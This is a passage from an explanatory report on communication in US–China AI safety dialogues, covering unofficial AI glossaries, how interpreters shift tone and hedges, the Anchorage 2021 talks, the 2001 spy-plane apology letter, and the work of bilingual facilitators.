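The AI definitions are also unofficial. Brookings warns that they are not authoritative, even where they quote government publications, and that official policy will supersede them. An American official at the new intergovernmental dialogue could use "loss of control" differently without breaking any promise. Governments may eventually take up such work, as they did with nuclear terms, but seven years passed between the scientists' nuclear glossary and that of the five powers. Until then, a delegation that quotes the other side's unofficial definition should ask whether its counterparts accept it.

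People can agree on a word while disagreeing on substance, and sometimes they agree on the word because it hides the disagreement. In Hawaii, many Chinese participants first dismissed "strategic stability" as a relic of the Cold War. Some later valued it as a euphemism for "mutual vulnerability", meaning that neither country can protect itself from the other's nuclear weapons. They recognized that American politicians would never accept the blunter phrase. Both sides could then say "strategic stability", but an American who used it had not necessarily conceded that the United States should stay vulnerable to China. The Americans now define it in their AI glossary as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. The definition is no longer limited to nuclear weapons, but it still leaves out the political assurances that Chinese participants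 wanted in 2011.

Definitions can also be bargaining positions. Dong Ting argued in a 2025 CISS commentary that uncertainty about AI turns the assessment of its risks into "strategic gamesmanship". In Dong's account, the American emphasis on existential risks from the most advanced models makes American technology companies essential partners in controlling them, while China calls AI safety a global public good that a few nations shouldn't monopolize. The Chinese definition of unacceptable weapons could also be seen as strategic, since it would leave most of the weapons that armies want outside a ban. A country that accepts the other side's definition may have conceded part of the negotiation before it starts.

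Parallel glossaries avoid that problem because neither side has to accept the other's definitions. But two governments can't run a channel for AI incidents on two different definitions of what to report. They can instead use the glossaries to find the disagreement, then write the rule without the disputed term. For example, they could agree to notify each other when a military AI system acts outside its instructions and its operators fail to stop it within ten minutes. They would still argue about whether ten minutes was too long, but an interpreter could translate the rule, and both sides would understand what they disagreed about.

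## How does an interpreter change the tone of a discussion?

Delegations can agree on every term and still misjudge how strongly the other side feels. Suppose an American scientist says "you might want to repeat this test", and the interpreter tells the Chinese side that they must repeat it. The interpreter has translated "test" correctly but turned a suggestion into an order.

### What carries tone

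Modal verbs such as "might", "should" and "must" show how certain or insistent a speaker is. Chinese has close matches for some of them, including 应该 (*yinggai*, "should") and 必须 (*bixu*, "must"). The very common 要 (*yao*) is harder to translate because it can mean "need to", "will" or "should", according to Xu and Liang's *Negotiating intersubjectivity by interpersonal and appraisal shifts* (2023). When a Chinese official says 我们要加强测试 (*women yao jiaqiang ceshi*), the interpreter can make it a promise ("we will strengthen testing") or an admission ("we need to strengthen testing").

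Hedges such as "perhaps", "I think" and 恐怕 (*kongpa*, "I'm afraid" or "probably") are short and contain no technical information, so an interpreter who is pressed for time can easily drop them. Without the hedge, a guess sounds like a firm claim. An interpreter who adds "perhaps" to be polite makes a firm claim sound tentative.

English and Chinese forms of address seldom match. Chinese has an ordinary word for "you", 你 (*ni*), and a respectful one, 您 (*nin*), so an interpreter working from English has to choose how respectful the American sounds. An American who calls a Chinese professor by first name probably means to be friendly. If the interpreter replaces the name with "Professor Li", the friendliness is lost, but a literal version might sound rude.

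A long pause before "yes" can show reluctance. In simultaneous mode, the interpreter may still be finishing the previous sentence during the pause, so people with earpieces miss it. In consecutive mode, everyone hears the speaker's own voice, but listeners who don't know the language hear anger or amusement before they learn what it is about.

An interpreter's tone of voice can also change the tone of a discussion. Wang's *The Speaker Is Being Impolite. How Is the Interpreter Interpreting That?* (2025) describes an experiment in which some interpreters said they left out a politician's angry tone because their training had taught them to sound calm and pleasant. Sarcasm is especially easy to lose this way. The politician had thanked a heckling audience for its "very warm welcome", which sounds sincere in a calm voice.

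A joke can also lose its tone in interpretation. An American who jokes, "Our model passed every test we were too lazy to make difficult," is probably making fun of the whole field. If the interpreter delivers the line seriously, the Chinese side may record it as an admission that the speaker's team used easy tests.

### One criticism, three versions

Imagine that a Chinese developer has just presented test results and said that a new model is safe. An American researcher replies, "I'm not sure these tests quite show that the model is safe." The interpreter could put this into Chinese in at least three ways:

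| Version | Chinese | Back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 我不太确定这些测试是否足以说明这个模型是安全的 (*wo bu tai queding zhexie ceshi shifou zuyi shuoming zhege moxing shi anquan de*) | "I'm not very sure whether these tests are enough to show that this model is safe." |
| Sharper | 这些测试不能证明这个模型是安全的 (*zhexie ceshi buneng zhengming zhege moxing shi anquan de*) | "These tests cannot prove that this model is safe." |
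| Softer | 这些测试很好，如果能再多做一些就更好了 (*zhexie ceshi hen hao, ruguo neng zai duo zuo yixie jiu geng hao le*) | "These tests are very good, and it would be even better to do some more." |

The sharper version drops "I'm not sure" and changes "show" to "prove". The developer can fairly answer that no test proves a model safe, and the two may then argue about a standard the American never proposed. The softer version sounds like praise, so the developer will probably thank the American and move on.

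Even a close translation can be misunderstood. An American who says "I'm not sure" may be unsure, or may be politely saying that the tests are inadequate. If the American is being polite, a developer who takes the words literally will explain the same tests again, when the American wanted to hear about the missing ones.

If the developer replies 我们会认真考虑 (*women hui renzhen kaolü*), the interpreter could translate this into English as "we will give this serious consideration" or "we'll think about it." The American may hear the first as a commitment and the second as a brush-off.

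### What researchers have counted

Most of the Chinese–English evidence comes from the press conferences that China's premier and foreign minister give during the annual session of the legislature. Researchers can use recordings to compare what officials and journalists said with how the Foreign Ministry's interpreters translated it. They call a difference between the two a "shift", and usually try to exclude differences that grammar requires.

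*A corpus-based study of modal verbs in Chinese–English governmental press conference interpreting* (Zhang and Cheung, 2022) examined 20 press conferences from 2003 to 2022, involving two premiers and five interpreters. Zhang and Cheung rated the strength of each modal verb from 1 (such as "may") to 4 ("must"). About 40% of the 2,658 modal verbs in the English had a Chinese counterpart of the same strength, and 39% had no counterpart. The interpreters made 285 verbs stronger and 262 weaker.

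That is close to an even split. Many of the verbs were also added because English has to state what Chinese leaves implicit. The average strength of the modal verbs rose only from 2.49 in Chinese to 2.60 in English, while those at American press conferences averaged 2.17. So an American who finds Chinese officials insistent in English is mostly hearing how they spoke in Chinese. The ratings are rough, though. Zhang and Cheung score "would" as 2 in one place and 3 in another.

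Hu's 2024 master's thesis at National Taiwan University, *Interpreters' Mediation in the PRC's Government Press Conferences*, compared how interpreters rendered officials and journalists at press conferences from 2009 to 2023. Hu counted shifts in words that make a statement more forceful or leave room for other opinions. Interpreters made 1,727 such shifts in the officials' remarks, or about two for every hundred words. They added words slightly more often (628 times) than they omitted them (621), which is unusual because adding words takes more effort than leaving them out. Officials sounded more forceful and less open to other views in English. Foreign journalists also sounded less open after interpretation, but less forceful.

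Hu's examples show how small the changes can be. In 2015 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that Japan should not (不应, *buying*) lose its conscience, and the interpreter said "must not". In 2019 he said that a return to Cold War thinking would probably (恐怕) be unpopular. The interpreter said it "will be deeply unpopular", dropping the cautious "probably" and adding "deeply" for emphasis. Some of Hu's other examples are debatable. Hu treats a red line that "must not be crossed" as stronger than the Chinese 不可跨越 (*buke kuayue*), but 不可 can mean "must not" as well as "cannot".

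The interpreters also softened some of the officials' harshest lines. In 2023 the foreign minister compared the United States to a runner who keeps trying to trip a rival, or even to make the rival compete in the Paralympics. The interpreter said "trip or even injure", which kept the accusation but removed a joke that would have offended disabled people. In 2016, when a CNN reporter asked about a court case over the South China Sea, the foreign minister demanded to know how the reporter could already know the result. The interpreter said only that it was "too early to tell".

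An interpreter can soften the criticism in a journalist's question. Xu and Liang studied how one interpreter, Zhang Lu, rendered journalists' questions at six of the Chinese premier's press conferences from 2016 to 2021. Of the 111 shifts they found in the attitude expressed toward the government, 102 (92%) made the question more favorable or less critical. For example, *China Daily* asked in 2020 how the government would "contain" a wave of job losses. The interpreter said "avert", which implied that the losses had not yet happened. In 2017 a French reporter said that a large number of European businesses complained about the trade deficit with China. In Chinese, the interpreter changed this to "some" businesses and made the complaint milder.

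Xu and Liang counted only changes that they judged to be ideological or to alter the original evaluation, so the 92% depends partly on their judgment. Both studies nevertheless suggest that the interpreters made the government's demands firmer and criticism of it gentler. Simultaneous interpretation may have a similar effect. *A corpus-based study of the shifts of evidentiality in the institutional interpreting* (2026) found that interpreters at the foreign minister's press conferences from 2020 to 2022 made the original sound more certain and committed. However, in other counts of modal verbs at government press conferences, interpreters tended to weaken the original wording, but often strengthened it when the subject was the government's responsibility or ability.

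Researchers can't tell from a transcript why an interpreter changed something. An interpreter may have left out a "probably" out of loyalty to an employer, or because it was missing from their notes. The transcripts studied also come from televised events where the interpreters are Chinese diplomats. Unofficial dialogues exclude the press, so researchers have no public recordings of them to study.

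### How interpreters handle rudeness

Wang's experiment is closer to a heated dialogue, although nobody in it was negotiating. In late 2022, 18 freelance interpreters each gave a simultaneous Chinese interpretation of a six-minute speech that the British politician Nigel Farage made at the European Parliament in 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Wang had identified 18 rude remarks in the speech, which gave 324 cases to assess. The interpreters softened the remark in 61% of cases, kept about the same force in 20%, misrepresented it in 14% and omitted it in 4%. They made it harsher in only two cases.

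The interpreters told Wang that they left out or misrepresented remarks because Farage spoke too fast, but softened remarks deliberately. Some wanted to prevent a conflict. Others feared that listeners would blame them for insults, or remembered clients who had told them not to interpret rudeness.

The evidence is thin for Wang's conclusion that experienced interpreters tend to soften remarks less and make fewer mistakes. Of the three interpreters with more than ten years' experience, two kept the full force of 11 remarks out of 18. The third kept the full force of only three and misrepresented eight.

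Studies of real European Parliament debates, which Wang summarizes, also differ on how common softening is. Interpreters working from English into Polish softened 62% of rude remarks, while those working into French and Dutch softened about 25% and kept 62% at full force. Organizers can't assume that a professional will either preserve an insult or remove it, so they have to ask.

### Anchorage, March 2021

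On March 18, 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan met Yang Jiechi, China's top diplomat, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Anchorage, Alaska. After Blinken opened with tough remarks in front of reporters, Yang spoke in Chinese for about 15 minutes while the Americans waited for the interpretation, according to Reuters' *Quips on translators offer brief moment of levity in China-U.S. talks*. Yang then said in English, "This is a test for the translator." Blinken replied that the translator should get a raise.

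Anyone in the room who didn't know Chinese could watch Yang's face and hear his voice for a quarter of an hour before learning what he had said. According to SOAS's academic blog post *Drama in Alaska* (2021), he abandoned his prepared remarks. If so, the Chinese interpreter, Zhang Jing, had to rely on her notes and memory for much of the speech. Caixin's *Star Interpreter at Alaska Talks Graces Front Row of China Diplomacy* (2021) reported that a video of her performance made her an instant internet hit in China. Online praise for her composure is weak evidence of her accuracy, because most viewers were not comparing the two versions line by line.

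A journalist did make such a comparison, mainly of the American side's interpreter. Vice's *What the American Interpreter Got Wrong at Tense US-China Talks in Alaska* lists seven mistakes or omissions and suggests that they could have made the Americans sound more aggressive and less nuanced. Five of them are easy to compare:

| What the American said | What the interpreter said, in Vice's translation | Effect on tone |
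|---|---|---|
| "We do not seek conflict, but we welcome stiff competition" | "we will obviously face competition between us" | Loses the reassurance, but also "stiff" |
| Other countries feel "deep satisfaction" that the United States is back | They feel "deep dissatisfaction" and are "very happy" | Harsher and contradictory |
| The United States has "made major strides to control the pandemic" | It "effectively combatted the pandemic in a very short period of time" | More boastful |
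| China's actions "threaten the rules-based order" | They "cause harm to the interests of the world" | A broader accusation |
| The aim is to be "direct about our concerns" | The talks include "introducing to your side about our priorities" | Softer |

The list is better evidence that the interpretation was inaccurate than that it was consistently harsher. Omitting "We do not seek conflict" was serious because listeners who relied on the Chinese never heard the Americans' clearest attempt to calm things down. But the interpreter also left out blunt language. Vice gives the interpreter's words only in English, so readers have to trust the journalist's translation.

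Vice found one obvious mistranslation by the Chinese side's interpreter, which made Yang's speech milder. Yang had spoken of the "slaughter" of Black people in the United States, but the interpreter referred only to the Black Lives Matter movement.

At the end of the opening session, Yang protested about the Americans' tone. Bad interpretation can't explain much of his reaction, because he speaks fluent English, used to be a translator, and could understand Blinken and Sullivan directly. The interpretation may have changed the impression that other Chinese listeners got, though.

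### The "very sorry" letter

Sometimes both sides benefit when a translation leaves the tone unclear. On April 1, 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and China detained the 24 Americans after their emergency landing. China demanded 道歉 (*daoqian*), an apology. Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "regret", which translators usually render as the much weaker 遗憾 (*yihan*), according to The Seattle Times' *How to say 'sorry' in China?* (2001). The United States believed it had done nothing wrong by flying in international airspace and would not accept blame for the collision.

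After days of negotiation, the American ambassador sent a letter on April 11. The *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001) says "very sorry" twice, first to the Chinese people and the pilot's family "for their loss", and then because the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, "sorry" can express sympathy or admit fault, and the letter never says that the United States caused the collision.

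Each side then issued its own Chinese version. Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation* reports that the American version used 惋惜 (*wanxi*, "sorrow" or "sympathy") for the pilot's death and 非常抱歉 (*feichang baoqian*, "extremely sorry") for the landing. The Americans had therefore avoided using the character 歉 (*qian*), which implies that the speaker is at fault, for the death. Chinese state media used 深表歉意 (*shenbiao qianyi*, "express deep apology") for both, so Chinese readers saw 歉 applied to the death as well.

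A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that adding "very" to "sorry" in the US letter to China broke the deadlock over the spy plane. A Chinese language expert told the newspaper that there would probably have been no way out without that character (*'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*). The State Department said it was responsible only for the English, according to The Irish Times' *'Very sorry' letter from US ends spy plane stand-off with Chinese*. China could therefore tell its public that the United States had apologized, while the US government could deny this to Americans.

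For *Apologizing to China*, Glinert (2010) interviewed several American officials who had negotiated the wording of this letter and of another apology in 1999, and described the ambiguities as strategic. The negotiators had days to consider each word, but an interpreter who hears "I'm sorry" in a meeting has to choose between 遗憾 and 抱歉 in a second or two, usually without knowing which one the speaker's government could accept. Delegations that want an ambiguous phrase should draft it in both languages themselves.

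### Should an interpreter repeat an insult?

Professional codes favor accuracy. The interpreters in Wang's study who kept the full force of Farage's remarks cited their duty to be faithful. The most experienced of them added that the Chinese officials in the imaginary audience needed to know what was going on. Hu quotes a former director of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's translation department, who wrote that interpreters should not change or omit anything because of personal preference.

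A practical reason to interpret hostile remarks accurately is that they tell the other side how strongly the speaker objects. If an American calls a Chinese proposal "a waste of our time" and the interpreter says that it "needs more work", the Chinese delegation may spend months improving something the Americans will never accept. The American, meanwhile, will wonder why the remark had no effect and may try a blunter one.

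Several of Wang's interpreters preferred to soften insults, arguing that a faithful rendering could distract the audience from the purpose of a conference. Mediators in ordinary disputes often soften accusations too. When one party says, "You're lying about your test results," a mediator might restate it as a request for evidence that both sides can check. This keeps the useful part of the complaint and gives the other party something to answer.

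A mediator, however, normally rewords a remark in front of both parties, so the speaker can hear the new wording and say, "No, I meant that they lied." When an interpreter softens the accusation, neither the speaker nor the listener knows that anything has changed. That is a good reason for interpreters to keep the force of a remark and leave any softening to the chair or a bilingual facilitator, who can do it openly. One of Wang's interpreters had learned instead to begin with "The speaker said", which puts some distance between the interpreter and the insult without hiding it.

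An interpreter sometimes has to change the words of a remark to keep its force. When Farage accused his audience of being ready to cut off their noses to spite their faces, one interpreter used a Chinese idiom about lifting a stone and dropping it on one's own feet, which is about as insulting and much easier to understand. Refusals can be harder to translate. A Chinese official who says 这个有困难 (*zhege you kunnan*, "this has difficulties") may be politely saying no. If the interpreter translates this literally, the Americans may offer to help with the difficulties. If the interpreter says "no", the official sounds ruder than intended, and the translation may be wrong, because the official may have meant only that the plan was difficult. In consecutive mode, the interpreter can ask the official which was meant. In simultaneous mode, "that would be difficult for us" is probably the best choice,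 and the Americans should ask whether it is a refusal.

### What speakers can do

Speakers can prevent many of these problems by saying what kind of remark they are making. "This is a question, not an objection" takes three seconds to say and is easy to interpret. Such a label works best at the start of the remark, because a simultaneous interpreter then knows which tone to use for the rest. The American in the earlier example could have said, "I have an objection. These tests don't cover tasks that take several hours." This wording is more direct than the original, but it criticizes a specific gap instead of the developer's honesty.

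Speakers can replace some hedges with numbers. "I think there's about a one in three chance that this test misses the problem" is harder to distort than "it might possibly miss something." Speakers should also put an important hedge in its own short sentence, such as "I am not certain about this." An interpreter can easily lose a "perhaps" in the middle of a forty-word sentence but is unlikely to leave out a whole sentence.

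Idioms are best left out. In January 2025, Wang Yi used the phrase 好自为之 (*hao zi wei zhi*) in his first call with Marco Rubio, the new US secretary of state. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English summary said that Rubio should "act accordingly", while a foreign news outlet translated the phrase as "conduct yourself well", according to Language Log's *PRC Foreign Minister Wang Yi's not-so-subtle reprimand falls on deaf ears*. As a warning, the phrase means something closer to "you had better know what you are doing", according to Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*. Rubio later denied there had been any warning. A reader quoted in Language Log's *Diplo speak* (2025) thought the meaning depended on Wang's tone of voice, which a written summary can't reproduce. Translating an idiom word for word is no safer, because vivid images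 can mislead people who don't know the figurative meaning, as Bell (2022) warned in *Translators and traitors*.

Each delegation should tell the interpreters before the meeting how to handle blunt remarks, since earlier clients may have wanted such remarks softened. For example, a delegation leader who wants refusals interpreted plainly can say, "If I say no, please say no."

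## What can a bilingual facilitator do that an interpreter cannot?

Even an interpreter who follows such instructions perfectly cannot contribute to the discussion themselves. The interpreter may realize that an American and a Chinese expert mean different things by "loss of control", but has to keep interpreting. A bilingual facilitator can pause the meeting and point out the difference.

### How the two roles differ

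| | Interpreter | Bilingual facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Whose words do they speak? | The speaker's, so "I" means the speaker | Their own, so "I" means the facilitator |
| May they interrupt? | Only to hear or understand a remark, or to correct their own mistake | Yes, when participants are misunderstanding each other or getting stuck |
| May they explain or add anything? | Rarely, and they have to say that the comment is the interpreter's | Yes, if they make clear that the explanation is theirs |
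| To whom do they answer? | To the speaker for accuracy, and to whoever hired them | To the organizers, and to both delegations for a fair discussion |

When a Chinese expert says "I disagree" in Chinese, the interpreter says "I disagree" in English, and everyone knows the opinion is the expert's. But if the interpreter adds a sentence of background, the Americans will think the expert said that too. A facilitator, who speaks in their own name, can give the same background without misleading anyone.

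*Interpreting conflict mediation in Kosovo and Macedonia* argues that interpreters in conflict mediation often have to go beyond their usual role, for example by helping the mediator build trust and understand cultural differences. Almommani's *Navigating the Gray Zone* lists cultural clashes and strong emotions among the things that can turn an interpreter into a mediator. An interpreter may therefore be able to do a facilitator's work, but usually lacks the participants' permission.

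### What facilitators contribute

Peter Jones (not the European Commission interpreter quoted earlier) has run many unofficial dialogues. His handbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) describes three kinds of "input" that a facilitator can make: theoretical inputs, observations on content and observations on process. The list goes back to Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, and his colleague Cohen. Guest and colleagues adapted it slightly for AI safety dialogues, where they expected it to work, though they noted that the handbook is mainly about resolving violent conflicts. A facilitator can make all three kinds of input in one language, but knowing both languages makes each more useful.

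A theoretical input brings in an existing concept, model or research finding. A facilitator who reads both languages can bring in work that half the room has never seen, such as an untranslated Chinese testing standard. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the Chinese participants in Hawaii used the term "dual deterrent" for one country that can deter two others, which Western theorists already called "pivotal deterrence". A facilitator who knew both literatures could have saved the group some time by offering that one term.

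An observation on content concerns what participants are saying, especially whether they are talking past each other. A second language helps most here because the facilitator hears the original words as well as the interpretation. If an American proposes "evaluations" and a Chinese official answers about 检验 (*jianyan*, "inspection"), the interpreter may translate the official's word as "evaluation". The Americans will notice nothing wrong, but the facilitator will hear that one side is offering to study a model while the other is refusing to let foreigners inspect a company.

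The facilitator can then ask each speaker for an example. "Would it count if your own engineers ran the test and sent us only the result?" works better than "What do you mean by evaluation?", which usually elicits a definition that is just as vague. The two sides need such questions even when they have a glossary. Kulacki told a Carnegie Endowment audience that American and Chinese experts couldn't agree on the difference between "limited deterrence" and "minimal deterrence" even after compiling their nuclear glossary. Roughly, a country with a minimal deterrent keeps just enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, while one with a limited deterrent also wants to be able to fight a small nuclear war.

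A facilitator can also notice when two people use different words for the same thing. If a Chinese speaker warns about "AI actants" and an American warns about "rogue agents", they may argue for some time without realizing that they agree.

Bilingual mediators who handle private disputes describe similar work. Hernandez-Flores (2019), in *Bilingual Mediation*, argues that a mediator who notices that two parties understand a concept differently can start working toward equivalent terms. Daily Journal's *Bilingual mediation* gives the example of a supervisor who told a disabled employee *ponte las pilas*, which literally means "put your batteries on" but was meant as "get your act together". These are practitioners' accounts of their own work, mostly with Spanish speakers in the United States, and they don't compare results with those of mediators who used interpreters.

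Hernandez-Flores's own examples also show how this can go wrong. He suggests that an American might say "the truth is the truth", while someone from China might say it is in the eye of the beholder. A facilitator who explained a Chinese physicist's remark that way would be guessing from nationality and would probably offend the physicist. It is safer to ask the physicist what they meant. In Hawaii in 2011, according to Lindsey and colleagues, the Chinese participants argued with each other openly and often pointedly, so there was no single "Chinese view" to explain.

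The third kind of input, an observation on process, is about how the meeting is going. Jones once worked with two groups that each thought its own side's politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each was waiting for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing out the contradiction. Something similar could easily happen with AI. American participants may assume that Beijing can simply order its companies to stop releasing model weights, while Chinese participants assume the same about Washington.

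A bilingual facilitator can notice things about the process that a monolingual chair would miss, such as two Chinese participants who stopped talking when the discussion moved into English, or who keep checking a translation with each other. But the facilitator will also understand remarks that a delegation didn't intend for the other side. Carter and Watts, in *The Role of Language Interpretation in Providing a Quality Mediation Process*, count confidentiality among the essential principles of mediation. If the facilitator overhears a Chinese delegate whisper that an American proposal is hopeless, the facilitator should suggest a break without telling the Americans what was said.

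### Repairing a misunderstanding

The following exchange is invented, but its subject is realistic. Edelman said in Brookings' July 2026 conversation that both Chinese and American experts worry that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. The meeting uses consecutive interpretation, so the facilitator hears both versions of every remark.

An American scientist reports on tests of a new model: "We found no evidence that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon." The interpreter says 我们发现，这个模型不会帮助新手制造生物武器 (*women faxian, zhege moxing buhui bangzhu xinshou zhizao shengwu wuqi*), which means "We found that this model would not help a novice make a biological weapon." The interpreter has changed a lack of evidence for a danger into a finding that the danger does not exist.

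A Chinese scientist reasonably asks why, in that case, the Americans want more tests. The interpreter translates the question accurately. The American never said that the model was safe, so she takes the question as an attempt to twist her words and begins a rather cold reply about the importance of caution.

The facilitator interrupts in English and then in Chinese: "May I stop us for a moment? I think this is a translation problem, not a disagreement." Raising the problem early keeps the argument from getting worse. The facilitator doesn't criticize the interpreter, who has to keep working in front of the same people for the rest of the day.

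Next, the facilitator restates the American's point in Chinese: 他们的测试没有发现证据表明模型能帮助新手，但这并不证明模型帮不了新手 (*tamen de ceshi meiyou faxian zhengju biaoming moxing neng bangzhu xinshou, dan zhe bing bu zhengming moxing bang bu liao xinshou*). The facilitator then says the same thing in English, "Their tests found no evidence that the model can help a novice, but this doesn't prove that it can't," and asks the American whether that is what she meant.

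It almost is. She adds that the tests consisted of written questions, with no laboratory work. She hadn't mentioned this before, so the facilitator had left it out. The facilitator translates the addition into Chinese, then asks the Chinese scientist to say in his own words what he now understands and whether he still has a question. He says that the tests were limited and found no sign of danger. He no longer wants to know why the Americans want more tests, but he would like to know how many novices took part.

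That is a much better question, because a test with only eight novices could easily miss a real effect. The facilitator reached it by asking each speaker to confirm. If the facilitator had just announced the correct translation, the American would never have made the addition. Asking "Do you understand?" would also have achieved little, since most people say yes.

Guest and colleagues similarly recommend that any facilitator restate a participant's view to check it before responding. The bilingual version takes longer, perhaps two minutes for an exchange like this one, so ten would use 20 minutes of a 90-minute session. The facilitator should therefore interrupt only when a mistake would change what people argue about or agree to, and pass the interpreter a note about smaller mistakes.

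During simultaneous interpretation, the facilitator seldom hears the interpreter's mistake and has to infer it from the reply. When a competent scientist asks a question that makes no sense, the facilitator can ask what the scientist heard.

### When to switch languages

People who speak both languages switch between them naturally. Two Chinese-speaking researchers can often settle what 可解释性 (*kejieshixing*) means in half a minute in Chinese, while explaining the problem in English would take five minutes. In a small group where everyone understands both languages, each person can speak their own. Hertog explains in *Mediation* (The Linguist, 2017) that a bilingual mediation of this kind proceeds as if it had only one language. Nobody has to interpret or make a delicate point in a foreign language.

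This stops working as soon as one person in the group can't follow. Briggs (2016), in *Tips*, advises facilitators to ask in advance whether all participants are fluent in the meeting's language. If the organizer answers "yes...well, almost all," some people will miss part of the conversation unless somebody translates for them. *Ten top tips for working with multi-language groups* suggests asking second-language speakers how confident they are when their manager isn't listening. That is good advice for a delegation where a junior researcher may not want to admit in front of a general that the English was too fast.

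An American who hears three minutes of lively Chinese followed by "They were just discussing the translation" has a right to be annoyed, and may suspect that the delegation was agreeing on its position. A facilitator can prevent this with a rule that anyone may switch languages for up to about a minute to clear up a word, but someone must then summarize the whole exchange, including any disagreement, for everyone else.

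Switching languages also causes trouble for simultaneous interpreters. When a Chinese speaker switches to English without warning, the interpreters have to reverse direction. If they are slow to notice, Chinese listeners with earpieces hear nothing, just when the speaker has switched to stress an important point. Speakers should finish their sentence, say that they are changing languages, and wait a second or two.

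Because people remember what they heard in their own language, the group needs one record that everyone can see. Someone other than the facilitator should type each conclusion on a shared screen in English and Chinese, with a third column for anything still open. In the invented exchange, that person would write that the written tests found no evidence of help to novices, and that the number of novices was still unknown. The speakers should approve both versions before the group moves on. Lindsey and colleagues report that in Hawaii, the group chairs' slides the next morning gave everyone a chance to clarify their opinions and definitions. Keeping a record during the discussion would let the group catch mistakes even earlier.

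### Meals and side conversations

A facilitator's language skills may be most valuable when no interpreter is present. Saligram, a Georgetown University student who doesn't speak Chinese, took part in a student dialogue in Shanghai and Beijing in March 2026. The Peking University students spoke English with the Americans. In *Collaboration on the Other Side of the World*, Saligram (2026) recalls complaining together about final exams, discovering shared tastes in music, and slipping in the fresh snow. But she wondered how fully she could connect with her new friends when she couldn't joke with them or explain anything complicated in their language.

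Her account suggests that people can become friendly without an interpreter if one side speaks the other's language fairly well. It doesn't show that they can resolve a technical disagreement over dinner, and she notes that the students still differed on tariffs and critical minerals. The students were also young and had chosen to study international affairs. A retired Chinese officer with little English would probably have talked less.

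Facilitation Stories (2020), a podcast for facilitators, describes a conference in Switzerland where people worked together at tables even when they didn't understand each other's languages. This is easier for scientists, because two people who test models can communicate by drawing a graph. But they will need help when one of them wants to explain why the government would never publish that graph.

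Organizers can make this easier by seating people who share a specialty together and putting someone bilingual at each table. *Ten top tips* recommends pairing second-language speakers with a "buddy" who can repeat or paraphrase what others say. The facilitator can then help two people through a difficult ten minutes and move on. Interpreting for them all through dinner would keep the facilitator from helping everyone else.

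Side conversations have their own risks. Suppose an American and a Chinese participant agree over dessert, through the facilitator, to exchange lists of the tests their institutes use. The next morning, one thinks this meant the names of the tests and the other expects the questions as well. Before they leave the table, the facilitator should ask both to write down what they agreed, and should not mention the agreement in the full meeting unless they want that.

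### People who already do this kind of work

Several organizers of AI dialogues have the right background for bilingual facilitation. Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he says he began in AI at Tsinghua, moved into AI policy in Britain, advised OpenAI in about 2019, and then worked with the Beijing Academy of AI. He wanted Concordia AI to bridge "these different worlds". His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) calls Concordia AI a bridging organization.

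These careers show that people with experience of both countries' AI communities already organize meetings, but they don't show what happens when an interpreter makes a mistake. The advice that Heide helped write before co-founding the Safe AI Forum is more specific, but it treats facilitators and translators separately and doesn't discuss giving both jobs to one person.

Ordinary participants sometimes do a facilitator's work too. At the 2011 Hawaii meeting, a Chinese participant questioned why the United States sold arms to Taiwan while Taiwan's relations with the mainland were improving. Another Chinese participant answered by summarizing American policy. An American said it was useful to see that the Chinese side understood the reasoning, even if they disagreed with parts of it. The explanation was probably more convincing from a Chinese participant than it would have been from an American.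 Organizers can't plan such exchanges, but they are a good reason to invite people who know the other country well.

### Should one person do both jobs?

An organizer with a small budget may want the bilingual facilitator to interpret too. Mediators have another reason to like this arrangement. They depend on careful wording to calm a dispute, and may not want an unknown interpreter, whose work they can't check, to change it. Hertog says a bilingual co-mediator who also interprets seems to let mediators keep control, but he lists three problems: mental overload, the appearance of favoring the party who needs interpretation, and confusion between moving a discussion forward and faithfully repeating what people say.

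Overload is the most predictable of these. Simultaneous interpreters already have to rest after half an hour. *A multidimensional investigation of cognitive load and performance over time*, a study of simultaneous interpretation between English and Mandarin in court settings, highlights how hard the mental load is to manage and how this affects interpreters' performance. A facilitator also has to watch the clock, remember who wants to speak and notice who looks unhappy. Someone busy interpreting a long Chinese sentence will miss most of this.

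Separate interpreters solve that problem, but they add expense and time. *Messenger as the Medium of Communication* is a law teacher's account of interpreting in a mediation between a migrant farm worker and his former employer. The mediator was also bilingual and had worked with farm workers before, but still had a separate interpreter. The mediator and the interpreter both expected the mediation to be slow, and were still surprised by how long it took. This was one case, and it doesn't show how much of the delay came from the interpretation.

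The facilitator's power over meaning is a harder problem. In the invented exchange, the facilitator decided that there had been a mistake, stopped two senior scientists, and told each what the other had meant. Most of the Americans would have had no way to check. Court interpreters face a similar problem. NAJIT's *The Couch* (2021), a discussion column for court interpreters and translators, asks what an interpreter should do when a bilingual judge oversteps professional boundaries. Few interpreters would find it easy to correct a judge or the person running a meeting.

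Restating everything in both languages gives each speaker a chance to object, but the facilitator could still make the same mistake twice. Separate interpreters also help catch such mistakes. If the facilitator explains a point to the Chinese side only in Chinese, an interpreter can put the explanation into English so that the American hears what the facilitator said. The chair should tell the interpreters at the start that they may correct the facilitator.

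Either side may also think the facilitator is partial. Hertog warns that an intermediary may sympathize with one party because of shared ethnicity, gender or language. Both governments' suspicions make this problem worse in US–China talks. Wheeler reports that several Chinese organizations specialize in acting as go-betweens for officials and foreign experts, and that American participants suspected Beijing of closely tracking and coordinating the dialogues. An American delegation might therefore distrust even a fair facilitator from such an organization. A Chinese American facilitator could face distrust from both sides.

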